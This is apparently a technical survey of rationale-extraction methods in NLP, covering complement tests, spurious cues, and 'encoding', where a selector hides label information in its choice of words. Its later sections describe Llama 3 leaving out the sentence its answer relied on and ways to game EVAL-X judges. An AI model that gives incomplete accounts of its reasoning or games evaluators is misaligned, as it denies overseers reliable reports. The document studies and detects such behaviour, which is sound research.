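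Sufficiency has the opposite pattern. It distinguishes taste from filler only until the comment on appearance is in the rationale. After that, H(Y|R) stays at 0.47 whichever is added. A high margin in the comprehensiveness condition has the same effect as a generous word limit. The comment on appearance alone satisfies any margin up to 0.33 bits, but a margin between 0.33 and 0.53 bits forces the generator to add taste.

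A tight limit can also be unsafe. The derivation assumes the generator selects all of C or none of it, but a real review can give several reasons of unequal weight. Suppose a beer's head and lacing are each good or poor, independently and with equal probability. The label follows them when they agree and follows the head 80% of the time when they disagree. The comment on taste matches the head 90% of the time and has no other connection to the label. The whole review leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the label.

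If the generator may select only one word, it should select the head, which gives a discrepancy of 0.27 bits, compared with 0.11 for the lacing and zero for the taste. If it may select two, it should select the head and the taste, which puts a spurious cue in the rationale in place of the lacing, a real reason. The discrepancy is then 0.61 bits, because only the lacing is left in the complement and it predicts the label 60% of the time. Selecting the head and the lacing gives 0.32 bits, because the taste is left in the complement and predicts the label 82% of the time.

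Selecting by the comprehensiveness gap leads to the same mistake here, because the gap is 0.50 bits for the head and taste but 0.32 bits for the head and lacing. Selecting by sufficiency alone would give the correct choice, since the head and lacing, which are the two real reasons, leave less uncertainty about the label (0.36 bits against 0.47).

I also doubt that the causal graph fits the beer data. In the graph, an annotator reads the comments and then assigns the label, but on BeerAdvocate the drinker who wrote the comments also gave the rating. Both could reflect how much the drinker liked the beer overall. Suppose the appearance rating and the comment on taste each match this liking with probability 0.9, and the comment on appearance matches the rating with probability 0.9. Removing the comment on taste then raises the uncertainty about the rating from 0.35 to 0.47 bits, even with the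 comment on appearance in place. The real reason, the comment on appearance, would still rank first, with a discrepancy of 0.33 against 0.12, but the taste cue would no longer count as noise.

### Results on beer and hotel reviews

Liu and colleagues tested MRD on three sets of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, with rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. For beer, they used the original data, in which ratings of different aspects correlate strongly, rather than the cleaned version that Lei and colleagues had prepared. They measured F1 against human highlights and averaged it over five training runs.

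MRD's largest gain over the 2023 criterion, usually the strongest competing method, was 10.4 points, from 53.1 to 63.5, on beer palate at 10% of the text. The "up to 10.4%" in the paper's abstract refers to this gain. MRD also beat the 2023 criterion in the other 17 settings, but half of the 18 gains were below 1.8 points. In one setting, hotel cleanliness at 10%, a third method beat both (37.6, against 36.6 for MRD).

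MRD has the intended effect in the printed example, a wheat beer review labelled for appearance. It selects only words about appearance, whereas the model of Lei and colleagues selects words about taste, and the 2023 method selects the yellow colour but also "aroma is fruity".

F1 can't show whether longer rationales include spurious cues, because it counts a word about taste and a word of filler equally as errors. But the palate results fit the numerical examples. Between the 20% and 30% settings, the share of text selected rose from 19.6% to 28.2%, while the share of highlighted words found rose only from 69.6% to 70.3%. Almost all the extra words selected were off topic, although the model still missed nearly a third of the highlighted words. Unstable training could also explain this, since the 70.3% figure had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

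The experiments don't include the three-player game, the method most similar to MRD, so they can't show whether the gains come from dropping the predictor for the rationale or from using the complement at all.

Later papers have not tested MRD directly, but some of their results allow a rough comparison. *Breaking Free from MMI*, by much of the same group, rewards rationales whose representations have a large norm. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the lower layers of BERT as the generator and the upper layers as the predictor, and discard irrelevant words in stages. Neither method uses the complement. Both papers and the MRD paper quote the same scores for CR, an earlier method that assesses the sufficiency and necessity of each word. These are the F1 scores with BERT at about 10% of the text:

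| Method | Appearance | Aroma |
|---|---|---|
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| MRD (Liu and colleagues) | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Norm of the representation (*Breaking Free from MMI*) | 49.9 | 57.6 |
| Split BERT (Yuan and colleagues) | 56.8 | 64.0 |

The comparison is loose, because each group tuned its own models and MRD's appearance score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.8). Still, it provides no evidence that using the complement is the best way to avoid spurious cues in these reviews. MRD also did worse with BERT than with the smaller recurrent networks used in the main experiments, which reached 65.7 and 68.1.

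Yuan and colleagues offer a possible reason for the drop. They trained a recurrent network and BERT to predict appearance ratings equally well, then used each to predict aroma and palate ratings. BERT did better on both, so they conclude that it relies more on correlations between aspects. BERT may also have done better because it had learned more about words of praise such as "nice", which are real evidence about whichever aspect they describe.

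### When a spurious cue belongs in the rationale

"Loans" is a mistake for a reader who wants to know why the software company counts as the producer. One could try to remove such mistakes afterwards by dropping every word whose removal leaves the predictor's loss unchanged. In the three-word reviews, this would discard the comment on taste and keep the one on appearance. But it would also discard the second of two equally clear insults, which a moderator may need. The loss doesn't change in either case, so someone has to judge which words are reasons from what they mean.

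A rationale meant to show what a model uses should include any spurious cue the model relies on. Dai and Goebel imagine a model that predicts cancer from a radiology report because of the hospital's name, a pattern it learned from biased training data. They defend the name as a rationale because it accurately reflects what the model learned and lets the reader see that the prediction may be unreliable. Scoring the rationale by its overlap with human highlights would penalize the model for exposing the bias.

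A cue may predict the label in the data without affecting a particular model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports tests of ten candidate cues from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. The researchers removed each cue and measured the change in the model's predicted probability. They confirmed nine of the ten for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. RoBERTa was unaffected by three contradiction cues that BERT reliably used.

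A correct explanation would highlight those three cues for BERT but not for RoBERTa. Finding out which model uses them requires testing the model itself, because a complement predictor learns any label information in the complements, whether or not the model uses it.

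## Hidden label information that the complement does not show

A complement predictor can detect label information only if the generator left it in the complement. But a generator can use a word to decide what to select, leave that word out of the rationale, and still produce a complement that does not help predict the label.

### When a selection counts as encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition of such hidden information, which they call encoding. A reader learns from a rationale both what the selected words are and that the generator selected exactly those words. The rationale is encoding if learning that the generator selected them changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows the words.

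To write this down, let v be a set of positions in the text and X_v the words at those positions. Let E_v be 1 if the generator selects exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A generator's rationales are encoding if, with positive probability, they consist of words a at positions v for which

p(Y | X_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(Y | X_v = a)

The left side covers only the texts in which the generator selected these words, whereas the right side covers every text that has them in these places.

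The untrained generator from the earlier example, which picked a comma or a full stop from each review, meets the definition if we ignore the marks' positions. The generator's selection of a full stop reveals information about the label, even though the presence of a full stop does not.

Encoding requires that the selected words not already determine whether the generator selects them, and that the selection itself add information about the label. A generator that always selects the first word doesn't encode, because its choice is never in doubt. Nor does one that picks a word at random, because its choice is unrelated to the label. The absence of encoding guarantees only that whatever the rationale reveals about the label comes from the words themselves, a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". It doesn't guarantee a good rationale, since both of these generators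 are useless.

The definition is so strict that most sensible generators for real text probably violate it slightly. Suppose a generator selects "great" when the word praises the beer but not when it is part of "great disappointment". Among reviews with "great" in a given place, those where the generator selects it are more often positive. The rationale therefore counts as encoding, even though a reader who takes the highlighted word as praise is not misled. The amount of extra information matters, but the definition sets no threshold for it.

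### Position, prediction and control

Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. To illustrate encoding by position, they describe a method that explains whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. It selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely given all the observations, and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither feature has any bearing on the diagnosis, but among patients of the same height, those for whom the method selects height are much more likely to have pneumonia. The choice of feature encodes the label, as the choice between the first and last word does in the beer review example.

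Encoding by prediction selects words that look like evidence. In an imaginary set of film reviews, each review comments on both the writer's day and the film, and "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "not great". One review says that the day was terrible and the film not great. The generator infers a negative label from "not great" but selects "terrible", because that word signals the label better. A reader would assume that "terrible" describes the film. Puli and colleagues cite Hsia and colleagues for this kind of encoding, which Hsia and colleagues define as choosing words using the predicted label and nothing else about the model.

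In marginal encoding, the generator leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features, and give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart best predict the patient's outcome. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A generator can select the right image for each patient without ever selecting troponin.

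Language models do something similar when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues generated reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words behind its answer. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was. They had told the model to include all the words it had looked at, but also to list as few words as possible, which may partly explain the omission.

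### A hidden bit and the largest possible margin

Puli and colleagues give a three-bit example of marginal encoding. The bits a, b and c are independent fair coin flips. If c = 1, the label Y equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Here a and b correspond to the two adjectives, and c to the sentence that shows which one applies to the film. The generator selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never selects c.

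The selected bit always matches the label 90% of the time, so

H(Y|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

Someone who had all three bits could do no better, so H(Y|X) is also 0.469 and the rationale is exactly sufficient.

When c = 1, the complement consists of b and c. In this case b has no effect on the label, and c does not help predict it because Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever c is. The same holds for a and c when c = 0. The complement is therefore independent of the label, and H(Y|R^c) is 1 bit. The single-word rationale achieves a gap of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which equals I(X;Y), the largest feasible margin.

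Yet the rationale is encoding. Among all texts with a = 1, the label is 1 in 70%, because the probability is 0.9 in the half where c = 1 and 0.5 in the half where c = 0. If the generator selects a, the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A reader who knows the value of a but not the generator's selection rule should give label 1 a probability of 0.7. That reader's average loss is 0.637 bits, compared with 0.469 for a predictor that has learned the rule. Both would make the same guess and be right 90% of the time, so accuracy would not reveal the difference.

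Here are the entropies, in bits, for this rationale and some alternatives. The position code selects a if the most likely label is 1 and b if it is 0, whatever the values of a and b.

| Rationale | Words | H(Y\|R) | H(Y\|R^c) | Gap | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 | Yes |
| The same bit, together with c | 2 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 | No |
| Always a | 1 | 0.881 | 0.734 | −0.147 | No |
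| Always c | 1 | 1 | 0.734 | −0.266 | No |
| Position code | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | Yes |

Adding c to the rationale makes it transparent but changes neither entropy, so any penalty on length favours leaving c out. If the rationale is limited to one word, the one that omits c passes at every margin up to 0.531, while a fixed choice of a, b or c fails at every positive margin. In this example, the three-player game would therefore push a generator towards hiding c.

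A classifier trained on masks alone, like Jacovi and Goldberg's, would do no better than guessing, because the mask reveals c, which is independent of the label. The mask carries label information only in combination with the selected value. For this rationale, deleting words and closing the gaps instead of leaving blanks changes none of the entropies.

### What a complement can expose

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues argue that the predictive power of the complement reveals whether degeneration has occurred. The argument is sound for a rationale made up only of trivial information, such as punctuation or position. The complement still contains the symptoms and laboratory results in the pneumonia example, and the statement that the film was not great in the film review, so the label can be predicted from either one.

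In the coin example, the selected bit is the evidence, so it is not trivial, and the rest of the text is uninformative without it. Yu and colleagues' argument therefore holds for degeneration as they define it, but not for hidden label information in general. It also fails for a generator that selects all the evidence and adds "the" or "a" as a code. In both cases, the complement lacks the evidence that would reveal the code.

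*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives two examples in which the selection hides label information in the same way, but the complement reveals it in only one. Both involve a "switch feature", the paper's term for a feature that affects the outcome only through the range its value falls in. In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The generator can select the temperature on cold days and leave it out on warm ones, and the predictor learns to read the blank as "warm". The complement then contains the temperature on every warm day and a blank on every cold day. This determines the label, so the comprehensiveness condition rejects the rationale.

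In their other example, temperature determines which drinks drive a café's profit: coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and coffee, iced coffee and iced tea above it. The generator can again omit the temperature on warm days. If temperature alone is a weak predictor of profit, its presence in the complement will also help little in predicting profit.

Troponin may be more like the ice cream example than the coin example, because an abnormal value means that the heart is injured, which presumably predicts death to some extent without any image. A complement containing the troponin value would then be informative.

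Suppose, in the coin example, that a is 1 in 80% of texts and b in only 20%, with everything else unchanged. Guessing Y from c alone is now correct 74% of the time, and H(Y|R^c) falls from 1 to 0.83 bits. This still doesn't single out the rationale that hides c, because a rationale that includes c also gives 0.83, since the pattern of blanks reveals c anyway. If we delete the selected words and close the gaps, the two rationales give different results. The complement then leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty if c is hidden and 0.94 if c is in the rationale. Measuring the complement both with and without blanks can therefore help here, provided the hidden feature predicts the label to some degree on its own.

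### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score meant to detect encoding. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding rationale can reach the best possible value, and strongly detects it if every non-encoding rationale scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough for someone who can search freely for the best rationale, but not for comparing two imperfect rationales or for searching under a length limit too tight to reach the best value.

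The comprehensiveness gap does not meet even the weak standard, since the rationale that hides c reaches the maximum of 0.531 bits. Puli and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ROAR, which trains a new model on what is left after removal. Under ROAR, a selection is optimal if the new model can do no better than it would with no input. This is true of the complement in the coin example.

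Strong detection is a demanding standard, and an odd one for a score meant to measure quality. A strong detector must rank a rationale that always shows c, which gives a reader no information about the label, above one that shows the right bit every time. Scores like STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues developed for strong detection, are therefore better suited to screening out encoding than to choosing a useful explanation.

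### Retraining on pictures of cats and dogs

To test ROAR on images, Puli and colleagues built pictures from four square patches. The left half is blue or red, and the right half has one animal above another, each a cat or a dog. The top animal determines the label if the colour is blue, and the bottom animal does if it is red. They drew the colour and the two animals independently, so the images have the same structure as the coin example, with colour as c.

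They scored five selections. A higher score is better because it means the retrained network could predict less from the remaining patches. The scores appear to be losses in natural logarithms, where pure guessing gives a loss of 0.69, or one bit.

| Selected patches | Encoding | ROAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that determines the label | No | 0.69 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 |
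| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | Yes (position) | 0.51 |
| The patch that best predicts the label on its own | Yes (prediction) | 0.69 |
| The animal that determines the label, without the colour | Yes (marginal) | 0.69 |

ROAR gives the position code the lowest score, as Yu and colleagues' argument would predict. The code removes only one colour patch, so both animals and the other patch remain. In principle, a network could determine the label from these or from the position of the blank, which could bring its loss far below 0.51. The retrained network evidently missed much of this information, but the ranking is still correct.

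The score of 0.69 for marginal encoding matches the theory. Once the relevant animal is removed, the colour and the other animal contain no information about the label, so no network can predict it from them. In a simulation with five inputs, two of them noise, marginal encoding also scored the same as selecting every input.

The identical score for encoding by prediction needs a different explanation, because here the complement does contain label information. Suppose the colour is blue, the top animal is a dog and the bottom one is a cat. The label is "dog", so the method selects the dog and leaves the cat. If both animals are dogs, it selects the one that looks more clearly like a dog. So more often than chance, the leftover animal is not the one that determines the label, but sometimes it is.

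If a network could recognise the animals perfectly, and each of two matching animals were equally likely to be selected, the complement would leave about 0.69 bits of uncertainty, or 0.48 in the table's units. The table reports 0.69 in those units, which is a full bit, so the retrained network seems to have missed a pattern that a better one could have found. Therefore, only the marginal result demonstrates a limit of complement tests themselves. The prediction result may reflect the difficulty of training a good complement predictor on 8,000 small pictures more than it reflects such a limit.

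### Whether FRESH is a complement test

Puli and colleagues treat FRESH as a second test of this type. They describe it as predicting the label from the unselected inputs, with the selected ones deleted instead of masked, and extend their proof to it. The original paper, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), describes a different method. Jain, Pinter and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, use it to score the words, and turn the scores into a rationale for each text, for example by keeping the highest-scoring words. They then train and test a separate classifier on the rationales. No model in their method or experiments predicts the label from the complement.

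The proof is correct for a test that deletes the rationale and retrains on the rest, but FRESH does not do this. The conclusion still holds for FRESH because, in the coin example, its final classifier would receive the selected bit, learn that it matches the label 90% of the time, and do as well as a classifier with all three bits. High accuracy on the rationales therefore doesn't rule out marginal encoding either.

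### How often trained selectors leave out the switch

Joint training of a generator and predictor favours marginal encoding. Jethani and colleagues prove this for labels that depend on a different set of features in each branch of a decision tree. The generator can select the set for the current branch, and the predictor can infer the branch from which features were selected. The features that decide the branch then add nothing to the prediction but still increase the length penalty, so the best solution leaves them out.

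Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features, in which the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others matter. The eleventh feature matters in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases in which these methods did select it to incomplete training or, for L2X, to a limit on the number of features that was high enough to include it. Their own method, REAL-X, selected it every time. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections of features, so the predictor does not learn to infer the label from which features were selected.

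Ellinson and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't require the branches to use different features. A generator can always omit a switch feature when its value falls in one particular range, because its absence then indicates that range. With two equally likely ranges, it can omit the feature half of the time without losing any accuracy. In their runs on the same kind of data, INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. These omissions account for nearly all the relevant features that INVASE missed. Adding the switch by hand would raise the share of relevant features it selected from 83–90% to almost 100%.

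The match between 51% and the predicted half is suggestive, but half is not the maximum. The branches in these datasets use different features, so by the result of Jethani and colleagues, a fully optimised generator would never select the switch.

Ellinson and colleagues address this problem by replacing unselected features with random values from the data instead of blanks. In the coin example, the predictor would receive three plausible bits and could not tell which was real, so leaving out c would reduce accuracy. Their method found the switch in 100% of cases in the median run. They tested it on numbers and images, but a random word in a sentence would be much easier to spot than a random temperature. Their guarantee requires replacements that fit the selected features, which they acknowledge are hard to produce.

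A tight length limit can cause marginal encoding even without joint training. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single patch on the cat and dog pictures, it could not show both the colour and the relevant animal. It selected the animal and omitted the colour in every picture.

### Whether leaving out the switch is a fault

The answer depends partly on whether readers may draw conclusions from which features were selected. Yu and colleagues define the rationale to include its blanks, so its position counts as part of its information, and the rationale without c is perfectly sufficient. Jethani and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of features whose values alone give the label the same probabilities as the whole input. By that standard, omitting c is an error, because the value of a gives a probability of only 0.7, while the full input gives 0.9.

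Readers draw conclusions from which words are selected. A person who sees "hollow" highlighted as the reason for a negative film review will assume that it describes the film, and will usually be right. The figure of 0.7 therefore understates what a sensible reader learns. If a doctor only wants to know which image to examine, a rationale that shows the right image is sufficient, even if it omits troponin.

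A rationale that omits the instruction to reverse the adjectives is inadequate when the generator gets that instruction wrong. If the generator overlooked it, it would highlight the wrong adjective, and the rationale would look as convincing as a correct one. A developer would need to see the instruction to trace the error. Likewise, if a laboratory had mixed up a patient's troponin result, an explanation that showed only a chest X-ray would give nobody a reason to check the blood test.

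The omission is most serious for someone who wants to know what the outcome depends on. A researcher who collected these rationales from thousands of patients would find both kinds of image listed as predictors, but not troponin. Puli and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a noiseless version of the coin example. In a text with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the label is 1 and the rationale shows b. If c changes to 1, the label becomes 0 and the rationale shows a. Since a and b stay the same, a reader can't tell from the two rationales why the label changed.

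The same gap exists in methods that nobody suspects of using a code. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH guarantees which words the final classifier used but cannot readily explain why it received those words. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both be perfect without that explanation, so a designer whose readers need it has to allow enough words in the rationale for it and find some way to reward including it.

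## Other tests for hidden label information

The unselected text can be uninformative even when a rationale hides label information, so other tests examine the rationale itself. They try to separate the evidence in the selected words from what the choice of those words reveals about the label.

### A judge trained on random masks

A predictor can use a code hidden in the pattern of selected words only if it has learned that code. Jethani and colleagues therefore score rationales with EVAL-X, a separate network trained without the generator. EVAL-X learns to predict labels from texts in which each word has an even chance of being blanked out. Because these masks are independent of the text and its label, the network can't learn to associate a pattern of selection with a label. The score is the network's accuracy or loss when it predicts labels from the generator's rationales.

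For words a at positions v, the ideal judge gives the label its probability among all texts with those words in those places. The generator's own predictor learns the probability among only those texts in which the generator selected them (E_v = 1). By the same algebra as for any other mismatched predictor,

judge's loss = H(Y|R) + average KL(p(Y | X_v = a, E_v = 1) ‖ p(Y | X_v = a))

The last term is zero if the rationales are not encoding and positive if they are. For example, with the code that selects the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one, the predictor's loss is zero. The judge's loss is close to one bit, because "really" at the start of a review hardly reveals the label.

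In the example with three coin flips, c determines whether the label follows a or b. When the generator selects the flip that the label follows but leaves out c, the judge's loss is 0.637 bits and the predictor's is 0.469. When the generator also selects c, the judge's loss falls to 0.469. The judge's loss therefore distinguishes two rationales whose complements are equally uninformative.

REAL-X, a method from the same paper, uses this idea in training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs. The generator learns to select features that lead this predictor to the right label, with a penalty for each feature selected. Because the predictor never adapts to the generator's selections, it can't learn to infer the label from which features the generator selects. Jethani and colleagues found that fully training the predictor first works about as well as training it and the generator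 together.

They compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods on the handwritten digits, including L2X, which was allowed one pixel per image. They built BASE-X as a baseline that differs from REAL-X only in being jointly trained. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
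| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

REAL-X's predictor and the judge learn the same task from the same kind of masks, so their accuracies would be equal if both networks were perfect. The drop probably occurs because the generator has learned some selections that benefit from its own predictor's mistakes, and the judge doesn't make all of the same mistakes.

When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the judge and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, both close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 of the images by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. L2X came last although its accuracy under the judge was slightly higher than that of INVASE and BASE-X. With only 300 test images, differences of two points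 in accuracy mean little.

On the artificial datasets with a switch feature, 2.6% to 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-X's higher rate to its predictor having to work with random selections.

Some of the judge's errors on short rationales may occur because it never trains on inputs that short. A random mask keeps about half of the words, so it would keep ten or fewer words of a 100-word review less than once in 10¹⁶ tries. Jethani and colleagues compared the judge with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results, but a long text has too many subsets to do this for all of them. Puli and colleagues reduce the problem by training the judge on masks that the explanation method produces, assigned to texts at random. These masks have realistic lengths and are still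 independent of the labels.

### When a good score rules out encoding

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, meaning that no encoding rationale can reach the best possible score. If an ideal judge's loss equals H(Y|X), the lowest loss any rationale can achieve, then the selected words give the label the same probabilities as the whole text does. The generator's choice of words is a function of the text, so knowing that choice can't change those probabilities.

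This guarantee may not help under a tight length limit. In the coin example, no single bit reaches the optimum. The judge's loss is 0.637 bits for the rationale that hides c, 0.881 for one that always shows a, and 1 for one that always shows c. A search for the best one-word rationale under EVAL-X would therefore choose the one that encodes.

The guarantee also depends on using the loss rather than accuracy, because in the coin example the judge's accuracy is the same with and without c. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where several encoding methods matched the best possible accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure the judge's confidence, and uncertainty is often the only sign that the selection carried some of the information. Jethani and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC. AUROC measures how well the judge ranks texts by label, and it has the same weakness.

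### Words chosen to signal a known label

Hsia and colleagues showed how to score well under EVAL-X with words chosen only to signal a prediction. They trained a BERT classifier on film reviews and took its predicted label for each review. For every word in the training set, they calculated the ratio of how often it occurs with that label to how often it occurs with the other. The "explanation" was the ten words in the review with the highest ratios. The procedure uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label.

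The classifier was right on 92.5% of reviews. The judge, given only the explanation, was right on 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten, 89.4% with 20 and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy of more than 10% as a sign that EVAL-X has detected encoding, and by this rule explanations of ten or more words pass.

This criticism is weaker than it looks if EVAL-X is used to test data. Many of the selected words may be real evidence, such as "dreadful", which occurs more often in bad reviews because it expresses a low opinion. Others may be names of actors who appeared in bad films, but those also predict the label, and the judge is only meant to measure prediction. The criticism is decisive, however, if EVAL-X is used to test faithfulness to a model. The classifier might have used entirely different words, and the judge could not detect this because it doesn't involve the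 classifier.

Accuracy can also overstate how strongly the selected words support the label. Suppose "great" occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the two labels are equally common. A judge that receives only "great" should give "positive" a probability of 0.6. If the generator selects the word only in positive reviews, the judge's guess is right every time. Its log loss is still 0.74 bits per review, which would show that the word alone doesn't settle the label.

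A second attack uses the judge's mistakes. Someone with access to the judge can search each review for a single word that makes the judge predict the desired label. The judge's accuracy then equals the classifier's. To attack without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the judge with different random starting weights and let them vote. The real judge was right on 83.0% of the reviews with 50 words and 91.0% with 100 words. Keeping the judge secret therefore gives little protection if others have the training data.

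These attacks don't contradict the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes an ideal judge and uses the loss. They give an extreme example of a faulty judge, one that is certain of "positive" whenever it receives one noise variable and of "negative" whenever it receives another. A generator can then signal every label by choosing between the two, and reach the best possible score while selecting only noise. The danger is greatest when a generator trains against the judge, as in REAL-X, or when competitors can tune their methods to the judge.

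### A penalty for informative selection

STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, measures encoding directly and subtracts it from the judge's score:

STRIPE-X = average log p(Y | X_v = a) − α · average I(E_v; Y | X_v = a)

The first term is the EVAL-X score, which is the judge's loss with the sign reversed. The second is a weight α times the information that the act of selection gives about the label beyond what the words themselves give. This term is zero exactly when the rationales are not encoding.

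In the coin example, someone who knows that a = 1 gives label 1 a probability of 0.7. Learning whether the generator selected a reveals c, which changes the probability to 0.9 or 0.5. The average uncertainty falls from 0.881 to 0.735 bits, so the penalty is 0.147 bits times α. With α above about 2.5, the rationale that hides c scores below −1, and so below both "always a" and "always c".

The value −1 in this example is −H(Y), the score of a judge that receives nothing. Rationales that don't encode can't score lower, because they incur no penalty and a judge with some words can do at least as well as one with none. An encoding rationale scores below −H(Y) once α is large enough. So for any pair of one encoding and one non-encoding rationale, some value of α gives the non-encoding one the higher score. Puli and colleagues call this strong detection. Detecting a generator that encodes only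 slightly requires a very large α, so no fixed value is certain to catch every case.

A second network estimates the penalty by predicting the generator's selection from the selected words, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it. If the label improves these predictions, the selection and the label are related. This network must be retrained for each explanation method, whereas one judge can be used for many. A generative model that fills in the missing text can remove the need for retraining, but it has to produce realistic text.

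Puli and colleagues tested STRIPE-X, with α set to 20, on their pictures of cats and dogs, in which a colour patch determines whether the upper or lower animal gives the label. The scores use natural logarithms, so −H(Y) is −0.69.

| Selected patches | Encoding | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that determines the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
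| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best predicts the label on its own | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that determines the label, without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the three encoding methods above the fixed choice of the bottom animal, while STRIPE-X scores all three below that choice and below −0.69. ROAR, which retrains a network on the complement, gives two of the encoding methods the highest score in the test.

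However, the encoding in the last row is only narrowly detected. The two scores imply an estimated dependence of about 0.023. If the networks had recognised every animal, it would have been 0.216, roughly nine times as large. With α = 10 instead of 20, the score would have been about −0.64, above the −0.69 threshold, and the encoding would have been missed. A much larger α has the opposite problem. The top row encodes nothing, but at an α of around 200, its small estimation error would push its score below the threshold. Puli and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They chose an α that worked on explanations they already knew to be encoding or not, which is harder to do with a new dataset.

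They also applied the score to REAL-X with the same one-feature limit that had made it leave out the colour in every picture. In a simulation with five inputs and the same limit, REAL-X's selections matched the rationale that hides the switch in at least 80% of cases. STRIPE-X was below the threshold in both experiments. REAL-X prevents a predictor from learning a code, but its generator can still choose a feature based on another feature that it leaves out.

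### Highlights chosen by Llama 3

The score requires only the texts, labels and selections, so it can also test highlights from a language model. Puli and colleagues applied it to the artificial film reviews. Over 70% of the time, Llama 3 had highlighted the right adjective in these reviews but not the second sentence, which determined whether to reverse the two adjectives.

One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and Llama 3 highlighted only "hollow". When the researchers replaced the second sentence with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, the model highlighted only "resplendent". It had evidently used the second sentence, because changing that sentence changed which adjective it highlighted. The prompt had also explained the sentence's role in two worked examples.

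To compute the score, Puli and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, one as the judge and one to predict the selection. They kept the 8,136 of 10,000 reviews that had one of the five most common selections. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated dependence was 0.114, which gives −0.497 − 20 · 0.114, or −2.78. This is far below −0.69, and any weight α above about 1.7 would have flagged these highlights.

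The researchers could use the score to identify the problem without knowing how Llama 3 chose the words, but they still had to read the reviews to find out what was missing. They suggest that better prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X, might produce highlights that don't encode. The reviews were built around a single switch, so the 70% figure can't be applied to ordinary reviews, where the words that change the meaning of others are more varied and often appear next to the words they affect.

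Omissions like this can affect other models as well as human readers. Some researchers train smaller models on explanations written by larger ones. Puli and colleagues warn that a small model trained on encoding explanations may learn to ignore inputs that the large model relied on.

### An attacker that looks for misleading selections

If a predictor has learned a code, someone else can use the code to make it give the wrong label. Liu and colleagues (2025) train a third network, the attacker, to do this by selecting words from a text, as the generator does.

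If the generator selects a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, the attacker can make the predictor classify a negative review as positive by selecting its full stop. If the predictor has instead learned that "gorgeous" is positive, this attack will rarely work, because few negative reviews contain that word. An attack that often succeeds is therefore a sign that the predictor relies on tokens that are common in both classes.

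The attacks are also used to train the predictor. It keeps learning from the generator's rationales, but it is also trained to give each label a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's selection. The attacker then searches for new weaknesses in the predictor, and the two steps alternate.

Liu and colleagues calculate what the predictor learns about a phrase that the generator selects from positive reviews and the attacker from negative ones. If the phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones, the probability it learns for "positive" is

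(P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂)

A phrase that never occurs in negative reviews gets a probability of 1, and one that occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews gets 0.75. Liu and colleagues cite this to reassure readers that real evidence survives the extra training even in the worst case, when reviews mix praise and complaints.

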